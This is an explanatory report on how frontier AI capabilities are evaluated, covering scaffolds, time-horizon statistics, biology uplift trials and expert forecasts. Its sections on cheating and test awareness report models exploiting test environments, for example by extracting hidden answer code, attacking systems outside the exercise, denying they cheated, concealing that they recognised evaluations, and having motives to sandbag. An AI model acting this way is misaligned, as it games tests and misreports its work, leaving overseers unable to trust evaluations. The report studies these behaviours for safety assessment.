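Readers who miss the distinction can also misjudge progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released less than two months later, at 99.95%. GPT-5.6's score comes from the official scaffold, on which GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7%. The newer model is much better on either comparison, but more than a third of the apparent 92-point jump came from the change of scaffold.

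Better elicitation can also push a score too high. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions used for the final score, the prompts may work only on those questions. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the United States and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends trying out ideas on a handful of questions, tuning on perhaps 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the remainder unseen until the final test. But dangerous capability suites are often small, so setting aside most of the tasks for tuning leaves few for the final test.

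### How to count a model that cheats

METR obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested on that scaffold, so METR had to decide how to score the runs in which it did so. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

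| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Each rule assumes something about how the model would have performed without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, but it could have taken a shortcut on a task it was able to solve properly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving the runs out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. Here they were not, because the model had cheated on several of the longest and most informative tasks, leaving METR with no data for them.

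METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the assumptions behind it had changed. It now depended on OpenAI's results being sound and on the model not departing suddenly from the trend. A new test should be able to detect such a departure.

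METR had earlier cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 for the same reason. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in some of its runs on hacking tasks. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise, and their frequency did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

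Testers can correct for cheating only if they find it. Asking the model is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI uses both an automated monitor and people who read the transcripts, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### The statistics behind a time horizon

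Even when everyone agrees on which runs succeeded, the time horizon depends on how analysts turn successes and failures into a single number. In March 2026, a researcher at METR published a note on how far the organization's estimates depend on such choices. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's probability of success, and t is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The model's slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's results on about 230 tasks, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

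The same curve yields a time horizon for any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% time horizon is 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had an h of almost exactly 12 hours but an 80% time horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Its success rate therefore declined slowly over a wide range of task lengths.

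The note focuses on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the limit of METR's tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. With so little data beyond h, the shape of the curve depends heavily on assumptions. The table shows how the estimate changed under some reasonable alternatives and one artificial test.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success (artificial test) | about 9 h |
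| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The artificial test improves the model's record but, surprisingly, lowers its 50% time horizon by a quarter, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubles. This happens because a steep logistic curve gives almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few of them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches the 50% mark later. Once those failures are removed, the curve can be steep again. The researcher also tried other curve shapes, which lowered the 50% figure for recent models by up to 35%.

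METR also checked whether public tasks had inflated the result, because a model might have seen them in training. Removing these tasks changed the 50% time horizon by no more than about 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all the drop came from RE-Bench's research engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. More likely, Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem, and a handful of tasks can shift the estimate by hours.

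Errors in task lengths are harder to deal with. METR either times people doing a task or estimates how long it would take, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR has overstated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. To correct for this, the researcher added more random error to the lengths, measured how the result changed, and extrapolated backward to no error at all. The method is rough, and the researcher could not rule out any reduction in the time horizons between zero and 60%.

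All these changes make models look less dangerous. So did METR's correction of a mistake in its fitting method that same month, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The revised estimates generally stayed within METR's confidence intervals, but only because those intervals are so wide. For the earlier Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An 8-hour threshold would fall well inside that interval.

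METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical decisions. For example, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Evaluators judging a threat that requires other skills therefore can't assume the software figure applies.

### Models that recognize a test

All of these comparisons assume that the model is trying. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, examined this assumption with GPT-5.5. The model understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, so a model inclined to sandbag would have had a motive to do so. GPT-5.5 answered all the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% of them in a third task.

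That result is less reassuring because in 52% of these runs, compared with 0% of the comparison runs, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to answer honestly, whatever it would do otherwise. The result shows that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would show its full ability if it had the same motive and no suspicion.

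A transcript in which the model never mentions a test is poor evidence that the model believed the situation was real. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognition rose from 72% for the previous model, while disclosure fell from 11%. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

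A model can also notice a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Nobody can correct a score for the effect without knowing its direction and size. The transcripts also came from an audit of behavior, and a model might well act differently on a test of hacking or biology.

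By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag on capability tests when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings by the law firm CMS. That finding is a year old and covers less capable models than today's.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior somewhat reassuring. The model cheated openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer such faults, because it might have learned to hide them. The argument is reasonable, but evaluators would see equally few faults in a model that really had improved. METR thinks that telling the two cases apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing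 does not provide.

### Methods nobody has tried

An ablation compares the methods that the testers thought of. It can show that one of them was inadequate, but not how well a model could do with a method they didn't try. This is obvious when a score is still rising at the largest budget, but testers can more easily mistake a score that has stopped rising for the model's limit.

Testers who vary only the length of a run can underestimate what a model can do. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, HealthBench scores leveled off within 16,000 tokens, but dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts and keeping the best raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%. Separate attempts helped much less in mathematics and software, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So testers can't assume that a technique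 that works in one field, or on last year's models, will work in another field or on newer models.

A score can also level off because the tasks are too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite even at 2.5 million tokens, so more tokens or a better scaffold could hardly have raised their scores. Measuring the effect of either change would require harder tasks.

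Outsiders may find a better method soon after the official test. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, while the developers of the Strands Agents software report 99.95% for the same model using their own scaffold. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games, and the public games may be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% overall on the official leaderboard. Even so, easier games alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

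Developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability therefore need a margin of safety, and past ablations offer some guidance on its size. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation after training improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. Such an average is of limited use for any particular test. Changing the budget or scaffold added 0.3 points on one benchmark and up to 80 on another, and the testers could not have known which to expect before they ran the experiment.

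## Trials with people: actor skill, the baseline and expert forecasts

Most threat models include a person who has to understand a model's advice and act on it, and ablations leave that person out. Uplift trials include that person, but their results vary widely. In one trial, novices with AI answered questions more than three times as accurately as novices without it. In another, slightly fewer novices succeeded with AI than without. The trials differed in their tasks, their participants, and what researchers gave the control group.

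### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

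Three tasks made up the core of the workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

The researchers wanted to imitate a novice working alone. They told participants what to achieve but not how, trained them only in safety and in using AI, and blocked email and messaging. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

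Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

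More people completed the individual tasks, so their results give more evidence about where AI helped. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
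| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. Almost equal numbers dropped out of the two groups, so dropout probably did not create the gap. But this was one of several comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance.

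Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the comparison group completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

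Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it depends on the five tasks being similar enough to pool.

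The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers chose its size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core workflow, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the success rate to about 17%. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it is weak evidence against a modest effect, and the results for individual tasks suggest that there was one.

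### Larger gains at a computer

A trial of tasks done entirely on a computer found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could compare answers from several models, which were about as old as those Active Site used. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

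Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. The ratio of the two success rates is about 3.4, which is the figure comparable to the 0.79 and 1.42 from the laboratory.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks where the two groups could be compared. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so some of the novices' lead may come from working longer.

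The study also used two different designs for its 57 participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, did the longer coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. The results on the written benchmarks therefore depend on ten people, although each answered many questions.

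A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory again tested physical laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would occur about 26% of the time.

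Romero-Severson and colleagues also had experts help participants who got stuck, which blurs the comparison because both groups had a source of advice that a lone attacker would lack. They describe the trial as a pilot to find out whether such studies are feasible, not as a measurement of uplift. It was useful as a pilot because it exposed the kind of failure that no written benchmark would reveal. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

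### Why the trials disagree

The format of the task probably explains most of the gap. In a written test, the participant can submit the model's answer, so the score largely reflects how good the model is. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% alone while novices with AI scored 25%, which suggests that people failed to use some of the model's knowledge because they overruled it or asked it poor questions. In a laboratory, the participant has to carry out the model's answer, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

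Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the view that much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practicing and can't easily put into words. But a lack of manual skill can't fully explain the failures. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and AI seemed to help most on that task. The tasks that nearly everyone failed involved more planning.

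Uplift can disappear when the control group receives the right materials. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper. Those with AI then scored 53% and those without it 58%, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that the paper already provided the help people would otherwise have needed from AI. The result is less reliable because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, it shows that an evaluation's conclusion can depend on a detail of the threat model, in this case whether the attacker already has the right document.

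Participants also differed in how well they used AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. Active Site's participants took a four-hour course, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

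Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since a trial can't detect uplift if most people succeed without help. Active Site's trial came close to meeting that condition, but almost nobody in the AI group could complete the workflow either. A very hard task works well if AI has a huge effect, but to detect a modest effect, researchers need a task that a fair share of each group can finish, or a record of how far participants got. Active Site's trial produced evidence of uplift only because it included such a record.

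Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should replace formal significance tests with detailed description, because they think people vary too much and trials will always be too small. Description is a better way to learn how AI helps, but a developer applying a threshold needs to know roughly how much it helps. A trial with five people per group cannot show that, however detailed the observations are.

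### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the Active Site trial say it tested the wrong people. Even a large improvement may not be enough for a novice to succeed, while a trained biologist may be missing only one or two steps. Trained people also ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. If so, AI will make experts dangerous well before it makes novices dangerous, and developers who wait for novices to succeed will recognize the danger too late.

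Hong and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They suggest that novices may not know enough to judge an answer or think of the next question, which would explain why AI seems to help trained scientists more than it helped their participants. One of the people who ran the trial also writes, in METR's account of its lessons, that the trial directly addresses only one threat model.

One good reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so a small rise in novices' success rate could add more attackers than a large rise among experts. Another is that experts have less room to improve if they can already do most of the work. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it found that experts could consistently construct largely feasible plans for a biological catastrophe. AI might save such people time without enabling them to do anything they couldn't do before. Saving time could still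 matter, since it might let one expert do the work of a team or lead someone to make an attempt that would otherwise have taken too long.

Few trials have compared the two groups directly. In early 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. This fits the critics' argument, but neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Active Site found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI on cell culture. That is weak evidence about experts, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice.

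Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or defense. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Anthropic reports that their protocols were significantly better than those of participants who had only the internet. In the other trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and the graders judged that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

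These trials come closer to the critics' threat model, but they tested written plans. Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out. The laboratory evidence covered here comes from novices, while the evidence on experts comes from written plans, so a difference between the two could be due to either the people or the task.

The division into novices and experts is too coarse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. Someone with a PhD in plant genetics, for example, would be an expert at handling DNA but close to a novice at growing a human virus. In tests for Anthropic, experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview reported that it helped most in the areas they knew least. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at noticing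 errors in those areas, so some of that help may have been wrong.

Critics are right that a model may help trained people even if trials find that it helps novices little, but the trials do not yet show that experts gain more. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Until someone runs them, conclusions about how much a model helps skilled attackers have to rely mostly on judgment.

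### Uplift compared with what

All of the biology trials described here except Anthropic's compared AI with the internet alone. That comparison shows what AI as a whole adds. For a decision about releasing a particular model, the control group should have the best tools available without it, because attackers who cannot get that model will use another.

Anthropic's protocol trial shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The company says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which included chatbots, but its control group had only the internet. If anything, the trial therefore overstates uplift by Anthropic's own definition, though probably not by much, since the chatbots of 2023 were far weaker than current ones. The gain over an older model also depends on which model is used for comparison. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with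 Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the earlier Opus 4.5, so the improvement is 2.3 over Opus 4.6 but only 1.3 over Opus 4.5.

Oddly, the newer Opus model did worse. Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three, and each group had only ten to twelve people. Differences in scheduling or participants may have mattered as much as the difference between the two models. Developers who use an older model as the baseline should test both models at the same time and randomly assign participants to them.

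Even in a sound trial, a moving baseline can also hide how much risk builds up across releases. If five successive models each raised attackers' success by 20% over the previous model, each release would look like a small step, but together they would multiply success by about 2.5. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, avoids this problem. Eventually, though, every new model will look dangerous compared with a world without chatbots, so a fixed baseline will reveal little about any single release. A developer could report both, using the fixed baseline to decide how strong safeguards across the industry need to be and the moving one to estimate what its own release adds.

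In cybersecurity, the baseline includes older AI models and a lot of existing software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had presented as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The review reaches a different conclusion about each skill.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The baseline is clear here because the same benchmarks were run on the earlier models.

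The most striking evidence on finding flaws is a before-and-after comparison. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies were searching much harder as well as using a better tool. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

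Epoch AI cites some evidence that they would have. The security startup AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large body of code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview would have looked impressive on most software if it were compared with using no tool at all, but it added very little to the tools curl's maintainers already had.

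Most software has had far less scrutiny than curl, and an attacker can choose the weakest target. The curl result is therefore much better evidence of the gap between Mythos Preview and earlier tools than of what the model could do against an average company. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantages were probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

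A trial that randomly gave some companies the new model and others an old one, with the same budget, would settle much of the question. Nobody in this example ran one, though it would be easier to run than a biology trial because the companies are already doing the work.

### Whether results from mid-2025 still apply

Models improve faster than researchers can run trials. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in the second half. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and current models are several generations newer than the ones most participants used.

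How far the result still holds depends on why people failed. A better model could change the result a great deal if the models gave bad advice, but might not change it much if people struggled with the manual work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reasons in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on molecular cloning, where people had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing any work by hand.

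The manual work was perhaps half as much of an obstacle as it had seemed in the original analysis. In that analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, and 12 of those 56 succeeded, a rate of 21% for the work by hand. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

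By a rough calculation, better advice might have about doubled the AI group's successes at cloning. Sixty people in the group got far enough to request materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of 32% compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who ended up with a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Cloning is also only one of the three core tasks. Even so, the estimate suggests that the apparent absence of uplift at cloning had a lot to do with the models of the time.

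Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely for the planning steps. The evidence is weaker for manual work. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*), though it studied working scientists, who have less to learn about laboratory technique than novices do.

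The internet group's results should stay useful longer than the AI group's, because new models don't change what people can do without AI. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main achievements, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Future researchers could compare a new AI group with this baseline, but only cautiously, because the participants would be different.

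METR proposes running trials about twice a year on several models at once, and using the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still predictive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within METR's estimated range for leading biology benchmarks. Staffing was a greater constraint than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Under METR's plan, developers would release models before the trial that covers them and tighten safeguards later if necessary, which works only for models they can still control.

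### What forecasters expected

Trials are slow and rare, so most verdicts depend on experts' estimates of what a trial would find. To test such estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) to predict the Active Site result before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The table shows median predictions of how many participants would complete the core workflow.

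| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' forecasts were too high, and the virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the most. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, so their ranking is weaker evidence than the fact that they all overestimated.

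The virologists seem to have judged the value of AI reasonably well but badly overestimated what a novice could do without it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, almost exactly the 1.32-fold estimate from Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to recover what a group believed about uplift, and there were only 17 virologists. A survey that asked only how much AI would help would not have revealed their error about novices, so evaluators who rely on experts should ask separately for the success rates with and without AI.

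METR's 2025 trial of software developers found an even larger error. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%, and the developers themselves had predicted 24%. Even after finishing the tasks, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

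METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speedup, but METR did not trust the size of the estimate. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit tasks that they might have had to do without it. Biology trials could have the same problem. As people come to depend on AI for ordinary research, an internet-only group will be harder to recruit and less like any real attacker.

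Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. In these two trials, however, forecasters tended to overestimate how much models help people. Adjusting every forecast in the same direction would therefore not correct both errors.

The survey also asked how likely it was that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the trial result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%.

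These changes are small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed before the trial. A quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range, while a fivefold uplift would roughly double the median forecast. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from beliefs that the trial did not test, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak and what else stops them. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result. Some may have moved toward the group without learning anything about the risk.

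After seeing the result, forecasters expected that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. Chance could easily move the result for 77 people by three percentage points, so that range is narrower than a repeat of the trial could confirm. The forecasters also made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the cloning failures to bad plans. After overestimating the 2025 models, they may now be underestimating later ones.

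Verdicts that use expert ratings carry some of the same risk. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the help that Mythos Preview gave on a scale from 0 to 4. It would treat the model as plausibly meeting its threshold for novel weapons if at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, gave it a 4. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. These experts had worked with the model, so they should be better informed than people predicting a trial from a description. But the developers in METR's trial had also used the tools, and still misjudged the effect on their own work. An expert's rating is good evidence of whether a model's advice is correct, but much weaker evidence of how far someone else would get by following it.

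## Assumption-based planning and its record

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the assumptions behind a plan and preparing for the ones that might fail. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. In a process called Army 21, the Army was then planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by projecting current trends forward. Once the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single projection was very likely to come true, and a plan built around one could be badly wrong. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the plan instead and asking what the planners had taken for granted.

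The method improves an existing plan and does not produce a new one. It has five steps: identify the important assumptions, find the vulnerable ones, define signposts, define shaping actions and define hedging actions. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, keeps the steps but calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

### Finding what the planners took for granted

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. They deliberately left out any test of whether the assertion is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" counts as an assumption, even though it looks like a fact, because somebody inferred it from indirect measurements. US joint planning doctrine, as quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), separates assumptions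 from facts "known to be true". Dewar's broader definition probably suits evaluations better, because testers can easily record "the model cannot do this" as a fact when they have inferred it from a test.

An assumption is important, or load-bearing, if its negation "would lead to significant changes" in the operations or plans. The Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies, but the assumption that it would have them was not important in this sense, because it would have kept the same doctrine if it had to fight a war alone. It would have had to rethink the doctrine if its long-range weapons stopped working, so the assumption that they would be effective was important.

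Planners rarely write down everything they assume, and Dewar and colleagues found that the best clues to the unwritten assumptions are the choices planners make. An army that chooses to stress offensive operations must believe something about the world that makes attack better than defense. An army's promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals very little, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. Similarly, an auditor can question a developer's choice to cap tokens at 10 million but learns little from its claim that it tested thoroughly.

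To show that planners have made an unstated assumption, the analyst has to point to where the plan relies on it, explain how the plan would suffer if it were false, and note that the planners never discuss what they would do in that case. Interviews, speeches and earlier studies can all provide evidence.

Dewar suggests other ways to uncover hidden assumptions. One is to show outsiders a list headed "all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", so they can add any that seem obvious to them and are missing. Another is to look for assumptions that the plan itself created. A company that refits its factories to match a cheaper competitor may come to depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, which did not matter before. Similarly, a developer that relies on a filter to block dangerous requests starts to depend on nobody stealing the model and running it without the filter.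 Dewar also recommends reviewing plans that are succeeding, because people may have forgotten the assumptions that made them work.

For Army 21, the RAND team read a September 1990 draft of the Army's future doctrine and interviewed its writers. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight unstated. The 1993 report prints nine as examples, and Dewar and colleagues judged in retrospect that only the unstated ones among the nine were arguably important. The sample is small, and the people who judged the assumptions had also found them, but the result suggests that a developer could publish an honest list of its assumptions and leave out the ones that matter most.

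### Which assumptions could fail

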